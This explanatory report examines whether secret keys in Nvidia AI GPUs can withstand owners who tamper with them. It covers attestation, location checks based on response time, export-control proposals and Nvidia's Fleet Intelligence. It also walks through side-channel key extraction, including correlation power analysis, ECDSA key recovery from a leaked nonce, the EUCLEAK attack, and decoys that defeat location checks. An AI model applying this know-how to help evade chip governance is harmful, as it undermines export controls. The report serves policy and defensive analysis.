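# Can secret keys stored on AI chips be assumed safe from tampering?

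## Which secret keys does an AI chip hold, and what depends on them?

AI chips are processors that train or run AI models. In data centres they are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which Nvidia makes. Each GPU in Nvidia's Hopper generation and the later Blackwell generation holds a secret key, a number unique to that chip. The chip uses the key to prove to a distant computer that it is a particular genuine Nvidia GPU running firmware (the low-level software inside the chip) that Nvidia approved. Nvidia built this feature for customers who rent GPUs in somebody else's data centre and do not want the staff there to read their data. Policy researchers and governments have since become interested in using it to check where exported chips are and what their owners do with them. In that use, the owner is the one under suspicion and has the chip on site for years. If the owner can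 copy the key out of the chip, the checks that rely on it fail.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

The secret number is a private key, and it is paired with a public key that anyone can know. Nvidia's GPUs use elliptic-curve keys. The private key is a very large whole number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG* on a curve, where *G* is a fixed point that everyone uses. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *d* from *Q* on an ordinary computer. To sign a message *m*, a device combines *m* with *d* to produce a short string *s*. Anyone who has *Q* can then check whether *s* matches *m*, and the check fails if even one bit of *m* has changed.

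A successful test shows that the signer knew *d*, but not which hardware computed the signature, because a laptop with a copy of *d* produces signatures as valid as the chip's.

A public key is only a number, so a verifier needs a reason to believe that *Q* belongs to an Nvidia GPU. A certificate provides that reason. It is a short document that contains a public key and its holder's name, signed by another party. That party's key needs a certificate too, and so on up to a root certificate, which the manufacturer signs for itself and the verifier has to trust. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, extracted the five-link chain of certificates from an H100, a Hopper GPU, by intercepting calls in Nvidia's attestation tools and in the driver (the software through which a computer operates the GPU).

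| Certificate | Whose public key it contains | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key with which the GPU signs reports about itself | The GPU |
| Device identity | The permanent identity key of this one GPU | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The Nvidia authority that signs device identity certificates | The driver |
| Model | An intermediate Nvidia authority | The driver |
| Root | Nvidia's root authority | The driver, though the verifier substitutes its own copy |

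Nvidia keeps the private keys behind the last three rows. The other two are inside the GPU. Nvidia burns the identity key into the chip during manufacture, and it never changes. The GPU derives the attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. A measurement is a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of a piece of code or a setting, so different firmware produces a different attestation key. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, which links the two keys.

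All this works only if the firmware that uses the keys is the firmware Nvidia wrote. The root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds its keys and checks the first software to run, is responsible for ensuring this. Its first program is stored in read-only memory. When the power comes on, this program checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware and starts it only if the signature is valid. That piece then checks the one after it, and so on. In the company's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) add that the hardware blocks any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset.

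Because Nvidia's firmware is closed, Gu and colleagues rely on the company's patents to infer that a small processor called SEC2 has exclusive access to the identity key. Nvidia engineers had said in a talk that a different processor on the same chip handles attestation. Gu and colleagues consider the discrepancy harmless because both processors lie inside the trusted boundary. That is right for a customer worried about a malicious host computer, but which processor holds the key would matter more to someone trying to find it in the silicon.

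### One request and its answer

Attestation is the procedure that uses these keys. Suppose a hospital rents an H100 and wants to check it before sending any patient data. The hospital's program runs in a trusted execution environment, a mode of the server's main processor (CPU) that is meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. Before the check starts, the driver inside that environment and the GPU's firmware agree on temporary session keys so that they can communicate securely over a connection the operator may be tapping.

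1. The verifier, a program on the hospital's side, fetches the certificate chain. It discards the root certificate that came with the driver, puts in its own copy, and checks every signature in the chain.
2. For each certificate it asks an online service of Nvidia's whether the company has revoked it.
3. It picks a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and asks the GPU for a report that includes it. An old report contains an old nonce, so nobody can record a good answer today and replay it next month.
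4. The GPU returns the report, with 64 records of measurements, and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks that signature against the attestation certificate. It then downloads the values that Nvidia publishes for genuine firmware and compares them with the measurements. One mismatch is enough for it to reject the GPU.
6. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, and programs can run on it.

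The GPU's report does not cover the driver. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user described loading a modified driver and finding that verification still passed. The reply explained that the GPU measures its own boot firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. Checking the driver is left to the CPU's attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the two are combined on servers with Intel processors: the remote party checks a signed statement from the CPU together with the GPU's report. The complete check therefore depends on private keys in two chips from two manufacturers, and someone who steals either key can falsify part of the result.

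### Where a chip can keep a key

A chip has to find its identity key again each time the power comes on. Designers have several ways to arrange this.

Nvidia stores keys in fuses, which are microscopic conducting links. During manufacture, a strong current blows selected fuses, permanently raising their resistance. Each fuse stores one bit, depending on whether it has been blown, so a few hundred fuses hold a key. Fuses are cheap and fit into ordinary chip production. The key remains in the fuses even when the chip is unpowered.

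Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts as an insulator, and a high voltage creates a tiny conducting path through a thin layer of oxide. Like a fuse, it keeps its contents without power. The conducting path is much harder to see under a microscope than a blown link, so designers often prefer antifuses for secrets, though a well-equipped laboratory may still be able to read some data from either.

Battery-backed memory is deliberately less permanent. A small battery powers the ordinary volatile memory cells that hold the key, and the key disappears soon after the power stops. A designer can connect the power supply to sensors in the casing, so that opening the casing erases the key. Makers of payment terminals and of the security modules that banks use rely on this. However, every device then needs a battery with a limited life, and the device loses its identity if the battery runs flat or a sensor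 gives a false alarm. These are serious drawbacks for a GPU that costs as much as a car.

A chip with a physically unclonable function (PUF) derives its key from small physical variations in its circuits instead of storing the key. One common design uses memory cells that hold no data when the chip powers up. Each cell settles to 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between its transistors, which the factory did not intend and cannot reproduce. Most cells settle the same way every time. The chip reads the pattern, uses stored correction data to fix the few cells that settled differently, and computes the key from the result. An attacker who opens an unpowered chip would find the transistors that produce the key but no written copy of it.

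However the key is stored, it has to be present in working circuits when the chip signs something, so better storage protects the key while the chip is off but does much less against an attacker who measures or disturbs the chip while it runs.

### Unique secrets, shared secrets and public keys

"The key in the chip" can mean several things, and they fail in different ways.

The identity key is a secret unique to one chip. Someone who extracts it can impersonate only that chip, and the manufacturer can respond by revoking one certificate. The attestation key derived from it is also unique, but less useful to a thief. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the company's verification service checks whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report, so a stolen attestation key works for only one firmware state. A thief with the identity key could certify new attestation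 keys for any state.

Other designs put the same secret in many chips. This happens easily with symmetric cryptography, which uses the same key to create and check an authentication code. NVIDIA has authenticated GPU firmware with AES, a symmetric cipher, since its V100 GPU. If a manufacturer protects firmware this way and ships the same file to every customer, each chip that must accept the file needs the same AES key. An attacker who extracts the key from whichever chip is most convenient can then use it against all the others. Revoking the key helps little, because that would also disable the uncompromised chips.

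An AI chip also holds keys that it needs only for checking other people's signatures. Their most important use for governance is licensing. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, suggests that a security module should block an AI chip from operating unless it has a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The obvious way to build this is for the regulator to sign each licence with a private key that never leaves its offices, while the chip holds the matching public key. An owner gains nothing by reading the public key out of the chip, but one who overwrites it with their own public key can issue themselves licences for as long as the chip lasts. The key in Nvidia's root certificate is also public, and a verifier brings its own copy of the certificate because a substitute would ruin the check.

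A licensing scheme of this design needs a chip whose contents the owner cannot alter, but it needs no secret inside the chip. Preventing alteration is not obviously easier than keeping a secret. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) sketches a version in which the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. The counter that tracks this use needs the same protection as the public key. So does the circuit that acts on the result of the licence check, because a chip that skips the check can run without a valid licence, just as it could if the owner had replaced the key.

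An AI chip holds more temporary session keys than any other kind. Gu and colleagues list 44 on an H100, each for one channel between the CPU and the GPU. These keys protect the customer's data and are lost when the chip resets, so they are of little use to a government that wants to know which chip is responding.

### Checking a chip's location by response time

Location checks show most plainly what rests on the identity key. A server at a known place sends a chip a nonce, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so the responder cannot be further away than

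*r* = *v* × *t* / 2,

where *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the speed of the signal. For ordinary optical fibre, a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, IETF (2026), gives 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. A round trip of 10 milliseconds then puts the responder within 1,000 km. Parts of the route may use radio links or newer kinds of fibre, in which signals travel faster, so a cautious verifier takes the speed of light in vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, and gets 1,500 km.

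Suppose a buyer has declared a GPU to be in southern Malaysia, and the server is in Singapore. The nearest point of the Chinese mainland is roughly 2,200 km from the server. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal would take at least 14 milliseconds to get there and back, so if a valid answer arrives in 10 milliseconds, whatever sent it is not in mainland China.

As Erich Grunewald put it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than the response time allows. They cannot conclude from a slow answer that the chip is far away, because Internet delays are not directly proportional to distance, as *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) notes. Cables take detours, routers hold data in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. An answer after 60 milliseconds gives a radius of 6,000 km in fibre, which includes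 both Malaysia and most of China, so officials learn almost nothing from it. A verifier could shrink the radius by subtracting a fixed allowance for signing, at 100 km in fibre per millisecond, but a responder that signs faster than the verifier assumed could then be outside the smaller circle without detection.

Suppose the owner moves the GPU to China and leaves a small computer in the Malaysian data centre to answer in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) calls such a stand-in a decoy. Without the GPU's identity key, the decoy fails. If it forwards each nonce to the GPU for signing, the answer arrives too late, because the trip to China and back adds at least 14 milliseconds. It can't store signatures in advance either, because the nonces are unpredictable. But if the owner has extracted the key and copied it to the decoy, the decoy can sign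 each nonce itself, and the answer reaches Singapore in time.

In this case, the server has correctly established that a device able to sign with *d* is within 1,000 km of Singapore. To conclude that the GPU is there too, the verifier must also assume that *d* exists nowhere except inside that GPU. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper backed by a vendor of location checks, assumes this when it describes the chip as containing a "unique, unextractable, private key". Tee and Happel do not accept the assumption, and they point out that Nvidia's own white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks from those its design is meant to withstand. They would rather identify each GPU by measurable quirks of its hardware than by a stored key.

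TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that an Nvidia official had described software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialised GPU cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that Nvidia had not specified how it would verify location during audits. If Nvidia relies on signed answers, it can revoke the certificate of any GPU whose key it knows has leaked. But a decoy using a leaked key would answer on time and with valid signatures, so Nvidia would have to learn of the leak another way, such as from an inspector who opens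 the rack.

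## Who assumes that the keys stay secret, and against whom?

Most researchers who propose governing AI through its chips do not claim that today's chips can keep a key secret from the chip's owner. They say manufacturers need to strengthen the hardware first, and they work out policies for the stronger chips. ASF and GeoComply, who call the key "unextractable", are an exception. Meanwhile, Congress and Nvidia are moving towards location checks that would run on chips with today's protections.

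### The assumption in the main proposals

In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS assumes that the keys will stay secret only if the chips are hardened first. It argues that leading AI chips already have much of the necessary machinery, but that manufacturers do not usually design it to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware in hand, so it needs hardening before anyone relies on it to enforce export controls. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that this would take leading firms between 18 months and four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, adds another four years, a figure also taken from CNAS's work, for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the firms had started in January 2024, hardened chips would become widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032.

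CNAS proposes that governments act before then. Manufacturers could begin with a firmware update that gives exported chips an early form of operating licence, as an extra precaution where the risk of diversion is high. Next they would make the chips tamper-evident, so that physical interference leaves permanent traces, and later try to make them tamper-proof. Officials would permit exports to riskier places as the protection improved, and a public prize would reward people who find weaknesses in the security hardware of current AI chips. The protection needed would depend on whether the setting is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial.

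Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, treated the assumption as unproven in a 2024 report. Ansari quotes their judgement that the H100's existing features, which Nvidia built for clouds where several customers share machines, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". They called for more research into keeping governance mechanisms secure while an adversary has the chip. One mechanism they described, offline licensing, would slow a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when its licence ran out, which would give the owner a strong reason to try to defeat it.

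Kulp was also a lead author on a later report, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, from a workshop for specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. In it, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list protection against tampering among the open challenges and say that the attackers to plan for may include states. They also say that how much confidence a government needs in a mechanism depends on what it would use the mechanism for. Officials might allow more sales to China if they could see what chips there were doing, but O'Gara and colleagues expect them to want extremely high confidence and other layers of defence first. The same mechanism might therefore be good enough to show that a Malaysian buyer still has its chips but much too weak to justify selling those chips to China.

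*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), written by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found response-time methods the most promising way to check a chip's location. According to Ansari, Brass and Aarne thought a purely software-based version was feasible and cheap, at less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. Software cannot change how a chip stores its key, so this finding holds only if the chips' existing physical protection is adequate.

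Ansari rates software-based location checks as feasible in the near term, but thinks that versions with strong tamper resistance still need research and development. He makes the same distinction for attestation in general, between building on features that companies already sell and resisting a state that has the chip. He considers response times harder to fake than satellite positioning, because an adversary would have to relay signals at the speed of light, but this holds only while the key stays in the chip.

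Lennart Heim, a researcher who has written widely on governing AI through computing power, has reservations that go beyond key theft. Ansari reports that Heim and colleagues considered it impossible, when they wrote, to verify in detail what a customer is computing without looking at the customer's code or data, although they thought confidential computing was getting closer to making this possible. Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield also warned that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and that central control of computing power could entrench those who already hold power. Better tamper resistance would not solve the verification problem or remove these risks, and it might increase them, because owners would find it harder to escape a regulator who abused the system.

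### What Nvidia says its chips withstand

Nvidia promises less protection than these proposals need. Its confidential-computing mode, which includes attestation, protects a customer's data from an operator who controls the server's software and may be tapping the connection between CPU and GPU. The company's 2025 white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks from this protection, as Tee and Happel noted. Intel and AMD also exclude physical attacks on their server processors, and Ansari says that confidential computing generally excludes sophisticated ones.

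This makes sense for the product Nvidia was selling. A cloud company that took a GPU apart to read a customer's data would risk its whole business if anyone found out, and the customer might have moved to another machine by the time it finished. But an owner who wants to evade governance can choose which of its chips to attack, spend months on the work and ruin several chips along the way. The identity key never changes, so it will still be useful at the end. A regulator who counts on the key staying secret through such an effort is relying on something Nvidia has never claimed.

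### Companies, private groups and states

Ansari divides attackers by their resources and sets a different standard for each. He thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether a chip is tamper-proof.

| Attacker | Likely methods | What the hardware should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting duties | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence check | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
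| Well-funded private groups in countries that tolerate them | Physical attacks on selected chips, with equipment on general sale | Make evasion cost more than compliance |
| States with laboratories for analysing faulty chips | Opening chips, probing them and altering their circuits | Leave evidence that someone can find later |

Ansari thinks that methods advanced chips already use in some form, such as signed firmware, can in principle stop the companies. He accepts that a state could open a chip and probe it, but argues that even a state could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one by one. He worries more about a state planting a backdoor during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then have it.

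The divisions are less firm than they look in the table. A company can pay a laboratory for work it could not do itself, and a government that wants its industry to have the chips can let importers use its own laboratories. An exporter therefore cannot tell from the buyer's name which tampering methods to expect.

Comparing the cost of evasion with the cost of compliance only makes sense for a company that could get a licence but would rather not pay for it. A Chinese buyer to whom the United States will not sell at any price cannot comply, so it weighs the cost of an attack against the value of having the chip. To deter that buyer, the protection has to cost more to break than the chip is worth to the buyer, which may be far more than the price of a licence.

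### When no inspector can reach the chip

For states, Ansari uses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as his model. The IAEA keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, inspects the sites that hold it and uses remote surveillance. By analogy, a state that has signed an agreement on AI could still break into its own chips, but this would leave damage for inspectors to find. Ansari credits this idea to CNAS, which said that tamper evidence could be enough if someone can occasionally inspect the hardware.

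Where inspectors can do so, the argument is good, though it depends on how many chips the owner opens. Suppose a treaty partner declares *N* chips and secretly opens *k* of them, and inspectors examine *n* chips at random. If every opened chip shows the damage, the chance that they find at least one is about

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*.

If the partner has opened 100 of 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance that they examine at least one opened chip is about 95%. If the partner has opened only one, the chance is 3%. Random inspection is much better at deterring a large programme of tampering than the theft of one or two keys. Inspectors would also have to see failed chips. GPUs break down in ordinary use, so an owner could otherwise report an opened chip as faulty and throw it away.

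If an owner declares a GPU in Malaysia but moves it to China, leaving a decoy to answer with a copy of the key, the damaged package is in China, where the inspector cannot see it. An inspector who visits the Malaysian data centre will find the GPU missing from the rack, so the tamper-evident package adds nothing to a simple count of the GPUs. The package also gives nobody a reason to visit, since the decoy passes the remote check.

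Ansari suggests that officials might also detect an attack remotely by looking for inconsistencies in a registry of chips, such as the same GPU appearing in two places at once. But an owner who understands the registry can avoid that inconsistency by letting only the decoy respond, and not the real GPU.

Tamper evidence is close to useless where a government refuses to admit inspectors. Ansari himself points out that the IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects. Smugglers give no such consent, and many chips are smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that investigators have uncovered. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted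 Nvidia chips were still reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

A chip in such a place has to protect its key on its own, by resisting an attack or by erasing the key when it detects one. CNAS seems to have accepted this, since it described full tamper-proofing as the way to make inspections less necessary. The argument for accepting less than full tamper-proofing depends on governments agreeing to let each other's inspectors in, so it does not apply to export controls on an uncooperative country, which is the use lawmakers have taken up first.

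### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. Under the text as introduced, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, the Commerce Department would have to act within 180 days of the Act becoming law. It would have to require location verification on covered chips before export, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at that date. Exporters would also have to report violations, such as a buyer disabling the tracking.

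The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* lists a Commerce Department study of further safeguards among the bill's provisions. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed to go into the annual defence legislation. The bill was not yet law at that point, and Congress still had to pass the defence package, as it has every year for half a century.

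The Act does not itself depend on secret keys. Eastland writes that it would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which leaves manufacturers a wide choice. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, explains that companies could use periodic on-site audits, an option meant for data centres with no outside connection. The group's *The Chip Security Act* also quotes a clause under which the law may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. The Act would therefore not force anyone to build the licensing schemes that CNAS and RAND described.

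The bill's 180-day deadline could still force manufacturers to assume that the keys stay secret. Critics of the bill told Transformer in 2025 that major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years. James Petrie, a computer security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the key for location checks. A manufacturer could probably start using it with a firmware update. But if the deadline remains in the final text, a manufacturer that chooses response-time checks will have no time for the hardening that CNAS considered necessary and will have to rely on existing keys with their existing physical protection.

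### CSET's assessment of location methods

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the available methods in a September 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, described the results in his interview with Tavenner. He and his two colleagues assessed physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, network mapping and "pings", their name for response-time checks. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria, and all the other methods fell short on security.

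CSET rejected inventory tools on security grounds shortly before Congress settled on a bill that, as Eastland describes it, would accept inventory monitoring. CSET wants the Commerce Department to accept only methods that meet all four of CSET's criteria.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. But pings miss any GPU whose owner has copied the key to a decoy, so their advantage shrinks as more smugglers learn to extract keys. Feldgoise recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicions. Some visits would have to be random, because inspectors who went only where a ping had raised a suspicion would miss the decoys.

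CSET asks less of location checks than Ansari's treaty inspectors would. Feldgoise says that preventing all smuggling is impossible and that the checks should provide leads and make smuggling more expensive. For that purpose, the key does not have to be impossible to extract. A smuggler who has to pay a laboratory to extract the key from every diverted GPU has higher costs than one who only needs a shell company, and many smugglers would presumably give up or make mistakes.

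### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has begun to require location checks before the law requires them. It introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, mainly as a tool for data centres to manage their own equipment. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to be official Nvidia partners, a status that gives them preferred access to chips. Enrolment was otherwise voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

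The announcement of 30 November went further. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI must now use the tool to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where they are. The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time. The estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is more than four times that number.

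Fleet Intelligence seems to rely on the chips' keys only on some generations of GPU. An open-source program that the owner installs on its servers collects readings from the GPUs and sends them to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid reports that it runs on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but that cryptographic attestation is available only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), which retells an article in The Register, does not exclude Hopper. It reports that the system signs readings of temperature, power use, configuration and network delay with credentials that every data-centre GPU receives during manufacture.

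If TecnoAndroid is right, an owner would not need to extract a key to falsify a Hopper GPU's record, and might only need to alter the program that reports the readings. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the owner would need a valid signature, so the key's secrecy matters there. But a signature cannot prove that a program on the owner's server measured the network delay correctly, so a reliable location check would require Nvidia to time the answers at its own end.

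Nvidia also told CBS News that it would check customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips were still there. Such a visit could expose a decoy with a copied key if it came after the owner had moved the GPU and the inspectors counted the hardware themselves. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the new rules or what the penalties will be.

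## Can a key be read from a chip's power use and radio emissions?

Some physical attacks need little more than an oscilloscope and time. In a side-channel attack, the attacker leaves the chip intact and measures the current it draws or the strength of its radio emissions while it runs normally. The attacker then infers the key from these measurements. Researchers have extracted keys this way since the 1990s, even from chips designed to prevent it, but they have achieved less on GPUs.

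### Why a working chip leaks data

A chip computes by switching transistors. Each switch moves electric charge, which uses power and produces electromagnetic radiation. The number of transistors that switch depends partly on the data. For example, a chip may switch more transistors when it adds two large numbers than when it adds 1 and 0 (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011, *Introduction to differential power analysis*). An attacker can measure the chip's total power use by putting a resistor in the power line and reading the voltage across it with an oscilloscope, or can pick up the chip's magnetic field by holding a small coil nearby. Engineers call each recording a trace.

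A single bit has only a small effect on a chip's power use. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 traces from a smart card while it encrypted random messages with AES, using a key they knew. They sorted the traces by the value of one bit that the card computed during the encryption. When the card computed that bit, the average reading was 116.9 units if the bit was 1 and 121.9 if it was 0. Individual readings had a standard deviation of about 10 units, so one trace was not enough to determine the bit. But with about 2,000 traces in each group, the uncertainty in the difference between the averages is only about 0.3 units, so the 5-unit gap is unmistakable.

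### Guessing the key one byte at a time

In 1999, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun showed in *Differential Power Analysis* how to recover a key from such small differences. The 2025 survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* credits Brier and colleagues with a widely used refinement, correlation power analysis.

AES is easiest to follow. Its most common version has a key of 128 bits, or 16 bytes. Near the start of an encryption, the chip combines each byte *x* of the message with one byte *K* of the key, and looks up the result in a public table *S*:

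*v* = *S*[*x* ⊕ *K*],

where ⊕ means that the chip compares the two bytes bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. The value *v* depends on only one byte of the key, which has 256 possible values. The attacker proceeds as follows.

1. Record traces while the chip encrypts many different messages, and keep a copy of each message.
2. Guess a value for *K* and compute what *v* would have been for each message.
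3. Predict the power use from *v*. A simple model counts the 1s in *v* and assumes that the power rises or falls with that count.
4. Calculate how closely the predictions match the measurements at each moment in the traces.
5. Do the same for the other 255 guesses and keep the best match. Then move on to the next byte of the key, using the same traces.

The usual measure of a match is Pearson's correlation coefficient. If *pᵢ* is the prediction for trace *i*, *tᵢ* is the measurement, and *p̄* and *t̄* are their averages, then

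ρ = Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)(*tᵢ* − *t̄*) / √[Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²].

A wrong guess gives predictions about values that the chip never computed, so ρ is usually close to zero. The right guess gives a higher ρ at the moments when the chip handled *v*.

Power measurements let the attacker check each byte of the key separately, so the attacker tests at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Someone with only the messages and their encrypted versions would have to test whole keys, because a test of a key with one wrong byte doesn't show that the other 15 are correct. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and a computer that tried a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

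Attackers can extract keys from unprotected devices quickly. *Power Analysis Based Side Channel Attack* (2018) describes a demonstration that recovered an AES key from 200 traces. Gamaarachchi and Ragel (2014), in *Accelerating Correlation Power Analysis Using Graphics Processing Units (GPUs)*, say an attack typically takes a few thousand traces and an hour's calculation on an ordinary processor. Kocher and colleagues attacked AES on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure, in a total of 125 seconds, including 65,536 encryptions. Noisier chips require more traces. The number grows roughly as 1/ρ², where ρ is the correlation, so a chip whose correlation is ten times weaker requires about a hundred times as many.

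### One leaked number reveals a signing key

The standard scheme for signing with elliptic-curve keys, the kind in Nvidia's GPUs, is the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). For every signature, the device picks a new secret random number *k*. Cryptographers call this a nonce too, but it is not the nonce that a verifier sends to a chip during attestation, which anyone may see. The device multiplies the fixed point *G* by *k* and takes the result's horizontal coordinate as *r*. It then computes

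*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*.

Here *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key, and *n* is a fixed public number. "Mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*, and *k*⁻¹ is the number whose product with *k* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. The full signature is the pair *r* and *s*.

A verifier knows *r*, *s*, *h* and *n*. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *d*, so the signature does not give away the key. But anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the equation:

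*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *n*.

Real values of *n* have 77 digits or more, but small numbers show the arithmetic. Let *n* = 23, *d* = 7, *k* = 5, *r* = 3 and *h* = 10. (This *r* does not come from a real curve.) Since 5 × 14 = 70 = 3 × 23 + 1, *k*⁻¹ is 14. The bracket is 10 + 3 × 7 = 31, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. Multiplying, 14 × 8 = 112, which leaves a remainder of 20, so the device publishes *s* = 20.

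Now suppose an attacker learns that *k* was 5. The attacker computes *sk* − *h* = 20 × 5 − 10 = 90, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23. The attacker then multiplies 21 by *r*⁻¹, which is 8 because 3 × 8 = 24 leaves 1. The result is 168, which leaves 7, the private key. The attacker can now sign anything with it.

The attack works however *k* leaks. In 2025, researchers obtained it from a server's memory traffic. The attacker may not need all of *k*. Kocher and colleagues describe a device whose power traces revealed 20 bits of *k* per signature on a 168-bit curve. An attacker can combine such fragments from several signatures using mathematical techniques called lattice methods and easily recover the key.

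### EUCLEAK

The German company Infineon is one of the largest makers of secure elements, which are small chips that store keys, sign with them and do little else. Manufacturers design them to protect their keys from someone who has the chip in hand, which is the protection that chip governance needs. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the French security laboratory NinjaLab extracted ECDSA keys from Infineon's SLE78 secure element by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. His main target was a YubiKey 5Ci, which contains an SLE78 and which people plug into a computer to log in to websites.

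The flaw was in Infineon's software for computing *k*⁻¹. It used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which repeatedly divides one number by another and continues with the remainder. For *n* = 23 and *k* = 5, the divisions are

23 = **4** × 5 + 3
5 = **1** × 3 + 2
3 = **1** × 2 + 1
2 = **2** × 1 + 0.

The results of the divisions, 4, 1, 1 and 2, are enough to recover *k*, since 4 + 1/(1 + 1/(1 + 1/2)) = 23/5. On Infineon's chips, how long each division took depended on the numbers involved. Roche could see the individual divisions in the electromagnetic signal and learn something about each result from the timing. He wrote a program that tried possible values and discarded those that did not fit the timings.

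As a countermeasure, Infineon had the chip multiply *k* by a random number *m*, called a mask, invert the product, and multiply by *m* again to get *k*⁻¹. The timings therefore revealed *mk*, not *k*. But *m* had only 32 bits, so an attacker can test all of its possible values, at most about 4 billion, against the published *r*. Roche used a faster method and found the mask in seconds.

Roche worked out the details on a Feitian A22, a programmable smart card with a similar Infineon chip. On this card he could choose the private key and run signature verification, in which the chip inverts a public number. Infineon had not masked that inversion, presumably because there was no secret to protect, so Roche could watch the same routine run on numbers he knew and learn what each kind of division looked like.

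He then recorded 200 signatures on the YubiKey, whose key he did not know, in about five minutes. Six of the traces looked suitable for his program, and five of those each gave him the private key. Matching the signals by hand took about 24 hours, which he thinks automation could reduce to less than one. He needed the YubiKey in his possession and had to remove its plastic case to get the probe close enough, but he did not have to open the chip's own package. He opened the cases of two other YubiKeys in a few minutes or less each, and the one he cut along its edge still worked.

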